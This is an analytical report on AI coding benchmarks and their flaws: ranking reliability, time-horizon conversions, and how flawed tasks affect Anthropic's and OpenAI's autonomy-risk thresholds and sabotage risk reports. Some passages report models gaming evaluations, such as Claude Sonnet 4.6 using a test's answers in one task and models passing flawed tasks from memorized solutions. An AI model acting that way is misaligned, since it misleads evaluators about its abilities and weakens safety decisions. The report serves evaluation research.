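The ranking of models on Real-SWE is nearly the reverse of their ranking on Verified. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from private code that the firm licensed from companies. In one task, every invoice is going out without tax, and the model has to make the billing service charge the right tax for each business, consult an outside tax authority and file completed sales. The instructions are brief, and the model must find the company's rules in its code and tools.

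Five models have scores on both tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash is last of the five on Verified and first on Real-SWE, while GPT-5.6 Sol is first on Verified and last on Real-SWE. But Real-SWE's ten tasks are too few to support a ranking. Specific Labs ran each model eight times per task, but if a model always passed some tasks and always failed the others, the standard error of a 25 percent score would still be nearly 14 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also leads on Terminal-Bench 3.0, so its last place on Real-SWE may come from these ten tasks or from its coding tool.

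#### Missing and distorted scores

The two leaders on Real-SWE, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, have no score on Vals AI's Verified list. Neither does Claude Opus 5.5, which leads Vals AI's Terminal-Bench 2.1 list. The comparison therefore does not include the newest models.

Fable 5's results are harder to interpret because its safety filters can pass a request to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), this happened in 20.9 percent of Anthropic's trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, scored 88.0 percent there against Fable 5's 84.3, but the two differ by only half a point on Verified. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that these fallbacks kept several independent testers from fully evaluating Fable 5, and that the fallback rate reached 100 percent on one test, ProgramBench.

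Even with that allowance, a Verified score near 95 percent does not mean a model can do nearly all paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to complete, and measures how often the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Fable 5 scored 16.1 percent, according to the newsletter Smol AI.

### How often the order carries over

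Vals AI tested 54 models on both Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1 in its standard scaffolds. Individual pairs of these models can support either side of the argument, so we compare every pair and count how often the model with the higher Verified score also did better on Terminal-Bench. We exclude pairs that tied on either test.

| Gap on Verified | Pairs | Same order on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Share |
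| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point or less | 67 | 36 | 54% |
| 4 to 6 points | 141 | 99 | 70% |
| 10 points or more | 745 | 699 | 94% |

A gap of up to one point on Verified predicted which model would do better on Terminal-Bench hardly more often than a coin toss would. A gap of about five points predicted correctly in seven cases out of ten, which is useful but unreliable, and a gap of ten or more was nearly always right. The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger, because Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks and chance must have reversed the order of some pairs.

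DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 accounts for 19 of the 46 reversals among the largest gaps. It scored 96.4 percent on Verified and 54.7 on Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek's V4 Flash 0731 scored lower on Verified but reached 67.0 on Terminal-Bench, so the scaffold or the time limit may have lowered the Pro model's score there.

The 70 percent figure for gaps of about five points is an average of very different results. When the better model scored between 78 and 81 percent on Verified, as in the usual example of 75 versus 80 percent, all 32 pairs kept their order. When the better model scored between 85 and 89 percent, only 5 of 21 pairs did.

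The pairs are not independent, however, because each model appears in many of them. Google's Gemini models do unusually well on Terminal-Bench given their Verified scores. They are the better model in 22 of the 32 pairs that kept their order, and the weaker one in 7 of the 16 that did not. The contrast is therefore partly due to Gemini and might not appear on another test.

The correlation between the two tests is 0.84 across all 54 models, but −0.17 among the nine that scored at least 93 percent on Verified. Excluding DeepSeek V4 Pro raises the second figure to 0.28, but with so few models, neither −0.17 nor 0.28 is clearly different from zero.

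### Converting a score into a time horizon

Some people try to convert a Verified score into a time horizon, METR's term for the length of task that a model completes half the time. When Anthropic published Mythos Preview's results, one such conversion put the model's horizon at 34.4 hours, up from 6 hours for Opus 4.6.

The method estimates how long each task took from the times at which developers saved their changes. It takes from METR's results a curve showing how success typically falls as tasks get longer, then shifts that curve until the average success rate over all the tasks equals the model's score. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

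Taken literally, the result means that the horizon doubled every 24 days between the two releases, whereas METR recently estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months. The person who made the calculation had never published the method, because Verified scores seemed to level off well below 100 percent and nobody knew at what level. If that level is unknown, the horizon "could really be anything".

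A simplified formula shows why:

*H* = 0.867 × (*S* / (*C* − *S*))^1.346

*H* is the horizon in hours, *S* is the score, and *C* is the assumed ceiling, the highest score any model could reach. The fraction divides the tasks a model passed by those it failed but could have passed. The two constants are chosen only so that a ceiling of 100 percent gives the original 6 and 34.4 hours.

| Assumed ceiling (%) | Opus 4.6 (hours) | Mythos Preview (hours) | Ratio |
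| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6.0 | 34.4 | 6 |
| 97 | 7.5 | 86 | 11 |
| 95 | 9.0 | 345 | 38 |
| 94 | 9.9 | 8,700 | 880 |
| 83.6 | 80 | Impossible | – |

Mythos Preview failed 30.5 tasks per run on average. With a ceiling of 100 percent, all of them count as real failures. With a ceiling of 95 percent, 25 of the 500 tasks are impossible and only 5.5 failures are real, which makes the horizon ten times as long. At 94 percent, only 0.5 real failures remain, and the formula gives a horizon of more than four years of full-time work. The horizon for Opus 4.6 changes far less over this range because it failed 96 tasks, and 66 remain after subtracting the 30 impossible ones.

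The ceiling may also differ between models. Suppose Opus 4.6 could pass none of the 82 tasks that OpenAI judged flawed, while Mythos Preview could pass any of them because it remembered or guessed the hidden requirements. Opus 4.6 would then have a ceiling of 83.6 percent and a horizon of 80 hours, more than twice Mythos Preview's 34.4 hours.

Even with a known ceiling, the benchmark has too few long tasks to estimate a horizon of many hours. Reviewers rated only 45 of the 500 tasks at more than an hour. In Vals AI's results, Opus 4.6 resolved 75 percent of tasks rated between 15 minutes and an hour, and 43 percent of those rated between one and four hours. That suggests a horizon of perhaps one or two hours on the reviewers' scale, well below six. Claude Opus 5 resolved 90 percent of the tasks rated between one and four hours and all three rated above four hours. Its success rate doesn't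 fall close to 50 percent at any task length, so any horizon calculated for it would be longer than almost any task in Verified.

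## What the flaws meant for developers' risk assessments

OpenAI and Anthropic also used SWE-bench Verified to judge whether their models were becoming dangerous. Under their policies, both companies track certain abilities as warning signs, including the ability to do long software tasks without human help. A misleading score could therefore affect which safeguards they gave a model.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

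OpenAI created Verified as part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to track catastrophic risks from its models. The ability to complete software engineering tasks alone was a key component of the Medium risk level in the framework's Model Autonomy category. Verified was one of several tests for this level. OpenAI did not specify in the announcement what score would put a model there.

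In 2024, OpenAI worried mainly that unfair tasks in the original SWE-bench would lead it to underestimate how well its models could work alone. A weak scaffold could also cause an underestimate. GPT-4 scored 2.7 percent on SWE-bench Lite with an early scaffold and 28.3 percent with a better one, so OpenAI argued that a risk assessment should allow for improvements that outsiders might make.

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, it still described tracking these abilities as an important part of the framework.

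### Anthropic's test on the hard subset

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable, and groups those safeguards into AI Safety Levels such as ASL-2 and ASL-3. One risk it covers is that models could speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep pace. The explicit threshold for this risk, called AI R&D-4, is the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

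Anthropic also set a lower checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. In its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic treated failure at these tasks as enough to show that a model had not reached the higher threshold.

Anthropic tested for the checkpoint with the "hard" subset of Verified, OpenAI's name for the 45 tasks that its reviewers had rated at more than an hour's work. A model reached the threshold if it passed more than half of them, averaged over ten runs. At first Anthropic used only 42 of the tasks, which it called "valid" without explaining the term. It had left 11 tasks out of the full benchmark when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the three missing hard tasks were probably among those 11. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* introduced the full set of 45.

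| Model | Date | Average tasks passed | Score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 9.65 of 42 | 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 15.4 of 42 | 36.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 16.6 of 42 | 39.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 18.4 of 42 | 43.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 20.4 of 45 | 45.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 16.45 of 45 | 36.6 |
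| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 21 of 45 | 46.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 21.24 of 45 | 47.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 21.7 of 45 | 48.2 |

None of the nine models reached the threshold. The change from 42 to 45 tasks makes some comparisons uncertain. On all 45, Opus 4.1 could have passed from 18.4 to 21.4 tasks, so it may have done better than Sonnet 4.5.

The subset matches the checkpoint only loosely. Reviewers estimated that 42 of the 45 tasks would take an experienced engineer one to four hours, while the checkpoint concerns tasks that would take an entry-level engineer at Anthropic two to eight hours. If the subset is easier than the checkpoint, failing it is stronger evidence that a model falls short, but only if the failures aren't caused by flaws in the tasks.

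Anthropic initially had a second checkpoint test, a METR task in which the model writes a program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. A model met the threshold if it succeeded in at least 20 percent of trials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, Opus 4 in 15 of 46, and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29. Anthropic then declared the test saturated, which left the hard subset as the only checkpoint test.

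The hard subset was the only test of autonomy that Anthropic reported for its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* cites the score of 36.6 percent as evidence that the model was below the ASL-3 checkpoint, and Anthropic released the model with the lighter ASL-2 safeguards.

### How flawed tasks raise the threshold

In a set of 45 tasks, each is worth 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.2 in the full benchmark, so a few flawed tasks can change the result. Flaws are also probably more common in long tasks like these.

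Anthropic said it had an expert reference solution for each group of tests, to guarantee that the tasks were solvable. For Verified, that solution is the gold patch. But a passing gold patch proves only that one fix can pass, and narrow tests like those in pylint-4551 reject other correct fixes.

Suppose that a third of the 45 tasks reject every correct fix that a model could write without inside knowledge. The model can then pass at most 30 tasks, but the threshold is still half of 45, or 22.5, so it has to pass three quarters of the sound tasks to reach it. A model that passes 70 percent of the sound tasks would score 21 out of 45, or 46.7 percent, which is the score Claude Opus 4.5 got, and Anthropic would conclude that it was below the checkpoint.

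The next table applies this example to all nine models, assuming they passed none of the flawed tasks. The last column shows how many tasks would have to be flawed for the model's success rate on the sound tasks alone to be above half.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Score on sound tasks if a third are flawed (%) | Flawed tasks needed to put it above half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.0 | 34.5 | 23 |
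| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7 | 55.0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 39.5 | 59.3 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.3 | 68.0 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.6 | 54.8 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.7 | 70.0 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.2 | 70.8 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.2 | 72.3 | 2 |

Nobody has published a count of the flawed tasks in the hard subset, but earlier figures allow a rough estimate. Of the 51 tasks that all ten leading systems failed in Liu and colleagues' study, about 17 were rated as taking more than an hour. At the flaw rates that Epoch AI and OpenAI found among often-failed tasks, 6 to 10 of those 17 would be flawed. Some of the other 28 tasks in the subset may be flawed too.

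If as few as six tasks were flawed and the models passed none of them, five of the nine models would have passed more than half of the sound tasks. But if ten were flawed and Opus 4.6 had passed four of them, from memory or by a lucky guess, it would have passed slightly less than half of the sound ones.

The flaws probably didn't change which safeguards any of these models received. Anthropic's policy was to have the ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects a model's weights from theft, in place or nearly in place by the time a model reached the checkpoint. If six tasks were flawed, five models would score above half, but all five already had ASL-3 safeguards. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 had only ASL-2 safeguards, but both would still score below half if ten tasks were flawed. The margin is small, though, since two more flawed tasks would change the result for Sonnet 4 and three more for Haiku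 4.5.

### Scores that are too low or too high

A test that rejects correct fixes can make a capable model look safe. Memorized solutions and weak tests raise the score, which can push a model over a threshold for work it can't do. A model that can solve 18 of the 45 tasks by itself would cross the threshold if it remembered the solutions to five more.

Anthropic's method was more vulnerable to scores that were too low than to scores that were too high. Anthropic treated a score below the threshold as evidence that a model lacked a dangerous ability, whereas a score above it would only have led to a closer look. Anthropic noted that doing well on its own set of AI research tasks would not necessarily show that a model could greatly speed up AI research. A score that is too high can lead to extra testing and perhaps unnecessary safeguards, but one that is too low can leave a dangerous model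 without the safeguards it needs.

Falsely high scores may also be easier to catch than falsely low ones, because a surprising success gives evaluators a reason to check. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to build a program that forecasts a series of numbers, and two attempts beat the threshold. Anthropic read the transcripts and threw out both results because the model had used the test's answers. Memorization is harder to see in a transcript, but to catch an undeserved failure, someone has to read a rejected fix and recognize that it is correct.

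The two errors can also cancel out. Suppose again that 15 of the 45 tasks are flawed. One model passes 18 of the 30 sound tasks and 5 flawed ones, while another passes 14 sound tasks and 9 flawed ones. Both pass the flawed tasks only by reproducing memorized solutions. Both score 23 and cross the threshold, though only the first can do most of the sound tasks. Without the memorized solutions, both would have fallen short, and the test would have been wrong about the first model instead of the second.

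### Staff surveys and sabotage reports

The hard subset lost its importance before any of these models reached the threshold, because models were nearing the limits of what Anthropic's other tests could measure. By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had passed the thresholds on most of the company's AI research tasks. On a second set of research tasks, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out AI R&D-4, it scored 0.604. Anthropic concluded that tests made of short, well-defined tasks could no longer settle by themselves whether a model had reached that level. It also asked 18 technical staff, most of them heavy users of its coding tool, whether the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job, and none thought it could.

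In the same card, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In each report, Anthropic would argue that the model is aligned or monitored well enough to keep the risk from harmful goals acceptable. Anthropic already had to make this kind of argument for any model that crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, so making it for all these models meant it no longer had to decide exactly when a model crossed.

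Three months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research ability and that the company would probably stop using them. Anthropic based its decision that the model was below the AI R&D-4 threshold mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It asked them whether, with three months of work on its tools and scaffold, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

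Several of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this view, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reports that each either had a different or easier threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection, and it put the final result at none out of 16. It doesn't describe a similar check on the eleven who had said no. A survey avoids the problem of broken tests, but this one was small, and the respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

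Staff also reported that Opus 4.6 had trouble managing ambiguous week-long tasks by itself and understanding the organization's priorities, weaknesses that a bug-fixing benchmark would hardly reveal. However, an experimental scaffold raised its best result on a test of speeding up code from 190 to 427 times the original speed. Anthropic had estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. The company described the model as in a "gray zone" and expected that models in the near future could well cross AI R&D-4.

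Anthropic still ran the hard subset on Claude Sonnet 4.6, released 12 days after Opus 4.6. The model scored 0.8 tasks below the threshold. Chance could explain the gap, since the standard error of a ten-run average on 45 tasks can be as large as 1.1 tasks. But little depended on the result by then, because Anthropic had already put the safeguards for AI R&D-4 in place. It released the model under the ASL-3 Security Standard and relied on the sabotage report for Opus 4.6, with a short supplement. In the supplement, Anthropic argued that Sonnet 4.6 was generally less capable than Opus 4.6, seemed similarly aligned, and was subject to the same monitoring and security.

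In its public summary of the decision to deploy the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic cites no benchmark threshold for autonomy and says only that a risk scenario called "autonomy threat model 1" applies.

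## Repairing or replacing the benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is still useful for evaluating weaker models. Claude Mythos Preview has scored 93.9 percent, so models below that score have room to improve. However, Claude Mythos Preview's last few points may come from flawed tasks that it passed through memory or lucky guesses. The benchmark is less useful for telling the leading models apart, and researchers have tried both to repair it and to replace it.

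### Dropping tasks that never separate the leaders

The easiest repair is to remove the tasks on which leading systems all succeed or all fail. Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty leaderboard entries on the 209 tasks that some, but not all, of the top twenty resolve. The spread of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but none of the 29 pairs of neighbouring entries differed significantly in the paired test, even then.

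The spread grew only because the total number of tasks shrank. On the full set of 500 tasks, the gap between the highest and lowest of the thirty scores is 8.8 points, or 44 tasks. On the smaller set, the gap is 18.7 points but only 39 tasks. A few of the removed tasks had set entries ranked below twentieth apart from the rest, so removing them lost some useful information.

Suppose two systems in the top twenty resolve 375 and 370 tasks and disagree on 61, which they split 33 to 28. Removing the 250 tasks that all of the top twenty resolve and the 41 that none do leaves the two systems with 125 and 120 out of 209, so the gap grows from 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points. But *z* is still 0.64, because the paired test uses only the tasks on which the two systems disagree, and none of those were removed.

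Liu and colleagues still see some value in dropping tasks, since it makes testing cheaper and stops scores from bunching near the top. However, a task that no current system can solve may be useful later. Claude Opus 5 resolved at least 26 of the 41 tasks that none of the top twenty systems had solved.

Strengthening the tests does more to separate the models than removing tasks. The stronger SWE-ABS tests shrank the leading tier, though they still could not separate models ranked next to each other. Removing the flawed tasks that the Auto Benchmark Audit found makes scores fairer, but models can still tie.

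### Adding more tasks

A larger benchmark can detect smaller differences. How large it needs to be depends on how unevenly two systems split the tasks they disagree on. As before, *b* and *c* are the numbers of tasks that only one of the two systems resolves. If the benchmark becomes *k* times larger with tasks of the same kind, the gap *b* − *c* also becomes *k* times larger. The typical size of a chance gap, √(*b* + *c*), grows only by √*k*, so *z* grows by √*k* as well. To raise *z* to 1.96, the benchmark must grow by a factor of:

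*k* = 1.96² × (*b* + *c*) / (*b* − *c*)²

Liu and colleagues applied this formula to the ten leading pairs of neighbours. They left out two tied pairs, because adding tasks that keep splitting evenly would never separate them. The median factor for the others was 52, or about 26,000 tasks. For example, a pair that splits 54 discordant tasks 28 to 26 has a factor of 3.84 × 54 / 2², or about 52.

About 900 tasks would be enough if the new ones favoured one system more consistently. Suppose the two systems still disagree on 10.8 percent of tasks (54 in every 500), but one of them wins 60 percent of these instead of 52. In about 890 tasks, they would disagree on 96, and that system would win about 58 of those and lose 38, which is just enough for statistical significance. The table extends the calculation to other splits.

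| Share of discordant tasks won by the better system | Discordant tasks needed | Total tasks needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51.9% (28 of 54) | 2,800 | 26,000 |
| 55% | 384 | 3,600 |
| 60% | 96 | 890 |
| 75% | 15 | 140 |

These totals are minimums. A four-in-five chance of reaching the threshold would take about twice as many tasks, or roughly 1,800 instead of 890.

Liu and colleagues suggest judging each new task by whether it adds this kind of consistent disagreement. But if the benchmark's builders keep a task because system A passes it and system B fails it, they are deciding the winner in advance. To avoid this, they would have to choose tasks for another reason, such as difficulty or the kind of work involved, and then check for consistent disagreement among systems that played no part in the choice.

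### Comparing the quality of correct solutions

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) uses an AI judge to compare correct solutions, which offers a way to learn more from tasks that every leading model passes.

The researchers selected tasks that the three best models of one half-year had all solved, taking up to 100 in each field, spread evenly across four levels of difficulty. For each task, the judge compared two correct transcripts and labeled one as coming from the more capable model. The researchers presented every pair in both orders to limit any preference for the first or second position.

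To turn these choices into estimates of ability, the researchers first had the judge compare older models whose abilities they had already measured, which showed how its preferences related to differences in ability. They then had it compare each newer model with the older ones, and checked the resulting estimate against that model's results on the remaining, harder tasks.

Only 50 of the study's 258 coding tasks come from Verified, through a small selection called SWE-bench Verified Mini. Of the rest, 119 come from AgentBench OS and 89 from Terminal-Bench 2.1.

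Across 16 newer models, the method had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that assigns every new model the average ability of the older ones. In coding, the method's error was 0.14, compared with 2.14 for the baseline. Methods based on single transcripts, using either a judge's score or features such as length, did not significantly beat the baseline overall.

An error of 0.14 is still too large to rank the leaders, because it corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.37 on the study's ability scale. The study's three best coding models from early 2026 were GLM-5.1 (estimated ability 1.91), GLM-5.2 (1.70) and Kimi K2.6 (1.46). The method can probably tell a strong new model from a mediocre one, but it could easily put the top two in the wrong order.

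The predictions are worse when the judge can't see a model's reasoning, but they still beat the baseline for all six commercial models the researchers tested on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The judge's errors on new kinds of models are a bigger problem. In mathematics, it underestimated the first reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units, several times its usual error. Removing their reasoning from the transcripts cut the squared error by only about half. If a future model worked in an equally unfamiliar way, evaluators might not notice the judge's mistake until they had harder tasks to test the model on, and the method is meant for when they lack such tasks.

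### The move to SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The public part of Pro has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. CAIS also switched its public dashboard from Verified to Pro. The leading models' pass rate on Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

OpenAI then audited Pro much as it had audited Verified. An automated filter checked each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. In the first, AI agents inspected the project's code, ran tests and looked for common causes of failure. They did this several times per task before a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task, forming an opinion from the task description, the tests and the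 gold patch before looking at the automated analysis.

The numbers of weak tests below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| Review | Broken tasks | Share of the 731 | Tasks labelled as having weak tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI agents, with a researcher's final decision | 200 | 27.4% | 30 (4.1%) |
| Engineers | 249 | 34.1% | 69 (9.4%) |

Weak tests account for about 39 of the 49 tasks separating the two totals. The agents and the engineers found similar numbers of tasks broken in other ways, about 170 and about 180 respectively. In these tasks, the tests demand unstated details, or the instructions omit a requirement or point to the wrong behaviour.

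Only these other faults can make a correct solution fail, so the effective ceiling on Pro is closer to 75 percent than to the earlier estimate of 70, which counted every broken task. The leading score is above both figures. The ceiling could be lower than 75, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July, after five months. By then it had rejected two benchmarks for similar faults.

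#### Why pull requests make poor exam questions

Pro has these faults even though its instructions can be very detailed. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* reproduces the 6,008-character instructions for one task, which is to add Google Books as a data source for a library catalogue. They list the functions the model must write, the files they belong in, and their inputs and outputs. Such a list would have made pylint-4551 fair, because solvers would have known to write `get_annotation`. But it also settles many design decisions that the model would otherwise have to make. OpenAI still found tests on Pro that require details missing from the instructions.

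The underlying problem is that pull requests were not written to test models, and their tests often reflect discussions that the model never sees. OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write new benchmarks for that purpose.

A pull request can still be a good starting point if someone rewrites the task. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the reference solution differs from the original pull request in 80 percent of the benchmark's tasks. Reviewers often found subtle mistakes in the original code, including a security vulnerability that they reported to the project.

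### Asking whether a maintainer would merge the change

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version of Cognition's benchmark. More than 20 open-source maintainers built its 150 tasks from 36 projects and spent over 40 hours on each task.

Each task has a list of criteria, and the maintainer decides which are "blockers", meaning that failing them would stop a merge. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on which criteria it meets and the weight the maintainer gave each one.

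Graders check behaviour with ordinary tests where they can. If a valid solution might fail only because it uses a different function name or error message, a language model adapts the tests to the submitted code. The graders also check that the solver's own new tests fail on the old code, as they should, and that the change doesn't modify unrelated files. Another language model judges qualities such as readability.

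Before releasing the benchmark, the maintainers tested their own grading by writing lazy or deliberately wrong solutions to see whether any would pass, and valid alternative solutions to see whether any would fail. By contrast, OpenAI's 2024 reviewers had only read the tests.

#### A correct change that scores zero

FrontierCode can still reject code that works. In one task, the model has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning in a program. When a warning has several lines, the maintainer wants them all to go through `LOG_WARNING()` in a single statement. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the others directly to the standard error stream.

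Opus 4.8 gets no points because its patch fails a blocker, even though the user sees the same text either way. Lu and colleagues explain that the lines could end up in different places if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()`. The concern is reasonable, but a contributor could fix the problem after one review comment, and another maintainer might have merged the code anyway. METR (2026) found that even patches a project has already merged can fail a second review.

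*SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) takes a less subjective approach. Its 303 tasks include requirements taken from real code-review comments, and separate tests check whether a solution meets them. Four models produced 644 solutions that passed the functional tests, but 221 of these (34 percent) broke a review requirement. The models received these requirements in advance, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can work out what a maintainer wants.

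#### Who runs the benchmark

Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promotes one of the company's models by citing its score of 50.0 percent on FrontierCode 1.1. There is no sign that Cognition favoured its own model, which fell from third to sixth among eight models when version 2.0 came out. But the company keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check the grading.

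Cognition's main claim about accuracy is also unclear. Lu and colleagues first say that FrontierCode has an 81 percent lower false-positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, which would mean it accepts fewer wrong solutions. Later they say it makes 81 percent fewer classification errors than other leading benchmarks, which would also count correct solutions that are rejected.

The scores don't compare models under identical conditions either. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that models run in different scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and Cognition's own Devin. Cognition also tests each model at every available level of reasoning effort and reports the best result, so models with more levels have a slightly better chance of a lucky score.

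### Tests that adapt to each solution

Senior SWE-Bench relies more on adaptive tests, so its instructions can be short. Snorkel AI's example of a realistic request is 639 characters long and names no functions or files. For feature requests like this one, an AI "validation agent" reads the submitted solution and writes tests to fit it, following experts' directions. The tests check what the program does, regardless of what the solver named its functions.

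To count as a "tasteful solve", a solution must pass both the fixed tests and the agent's tests. It must also score above 0.5 on a quality rubric, score above 2 out of 5 both for following the project's practices and for "relative taste", and stay below a set limit on a measure of unnecessary code. Claude Opus 4.8 led an early leaderboard with 24.0 percent. The 44 percent implied by Snorkel AI's later figures is probably higher because it counts correct solutions without the quality requirements.

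Adaptive tests avoid the main fault of narrow tests, but they introduce other errors. Two models attempting the same task may face different tests, and one set may be stricter. An agent that reads a wrong solution before writing its tests could also build that solution's assumptions into them. AI-written tests often miss mistakes, as the SWEPatchTest results showed. The quality thresholds also add some randomness, since a solution scoring 0.51 on the rubric can pass while one scoring 0.49 fails.

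### Whether the newer benchmarks separate the leaders

Cognition tested the same eight models on FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0. The reference solutions in 2.0 change 89 percent more lines on average than those in 1.1, and the tasks have 43 percent more blockers.

| Gap between models (points) | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First and eighth | 10.7 | 27.8 |
| First and second | 1.3 | 2.7 |
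| Second and third | 3.3 | 14.2 |

Dropping tasks from Verified also widened the spread of scores, but it didn't separate any more systems. Here the tasks are new and harder, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra now stand well ahead of the other six. The 2.7-point gap between those two means little. Liu and colleagues estimate that a benchmark of 100 tasks can reliably detect only gaps of at least about 17 points if we treat the two sets of results as independent. A paired test or repeated runs would lower that threshold, but probably not to 2.7 points.

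Some of the extra difficulty comes from requirements that the instructions don't mention. Version 2.0 puts more weight on "thoroughness", such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the user didn't point out. Good engineers do this, but testing for it resembles a wide test, which also checks for unrequested work. Cognition requires that a solver be able to infer such requirements from the instructions and the existing code. Reviewers could disagree about whether the composite-number feature in sympy-18199 could be inferred this way.

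*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) follows OpenAI's advice more closely. Practising engineers wrote 100 new change requests for 87 open-source projects in 11 programming languages. The typical request is 148 words long, and the typical reference solution changes 471 lines. Solutions can earn partial credit, but the grading also includes blockers. For nearly half the tasks, the grader first had to classify alternative, lazy and deliberately deceptive solutions correctly.

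Seven models attempted every task five times each. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7 percent, not a significant difference. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0 percent. The other three scored between 32 and 34 percent, too close to distinguish.

This separates the models into groups much more clearly than Verified does. The models also have room to improve, since none earned full credit in all five runs on 80 of the 100 tasks. However, Pigott chose the final tasks partly because they were difficult for current leading models. If some models influenced that choice more than others, the benchmark may understate their ability.

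### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for all these benchmarks. Each score would come with a report of how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, and which unstated details the tests still require. The report would also describe the remaining uncertainty and the precautions against leaked answers. If one part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, evaluators would publish a second score for that part.

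Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 percent on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, up from 68.5 percent for GPT-5.4. According to Ganhotra, the announcement did not describe the tasks or how they were checked, so readers could not judge what the 4.6-point gain meant.

A record of which tasks an audit found flawed can show where a gap between two models' scores comes from, though it can't separate models that pass the same tasks. As Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published the findings of its audits of Verified and Pro, but not the labels for individual tasks that readers would need to tell success on sound tasks from success on flawed ones.

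Liu and colleagues want every leaderboard entry to record the model, scaffold and version in a standard format, along with the number of attempts and any changes to the grading software. They also want evaluators to decide before testing whether a run that times out counts as a failure, because that choice can noticeably change a score.

Publishing this much detail could help future models cheat, because a list of unstated requirements is close to an answer key and could end up in training data. FrontierCode avoids this by keeping its tasks private, but readers then have to trust Cognition. Pigott released 24 of the ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks with their graders and kept the other 76 private, so outsiders can inspect a sample. For a public set like Verified, auditors could name each flawed task and the type of flaw without revealing the missing detail.
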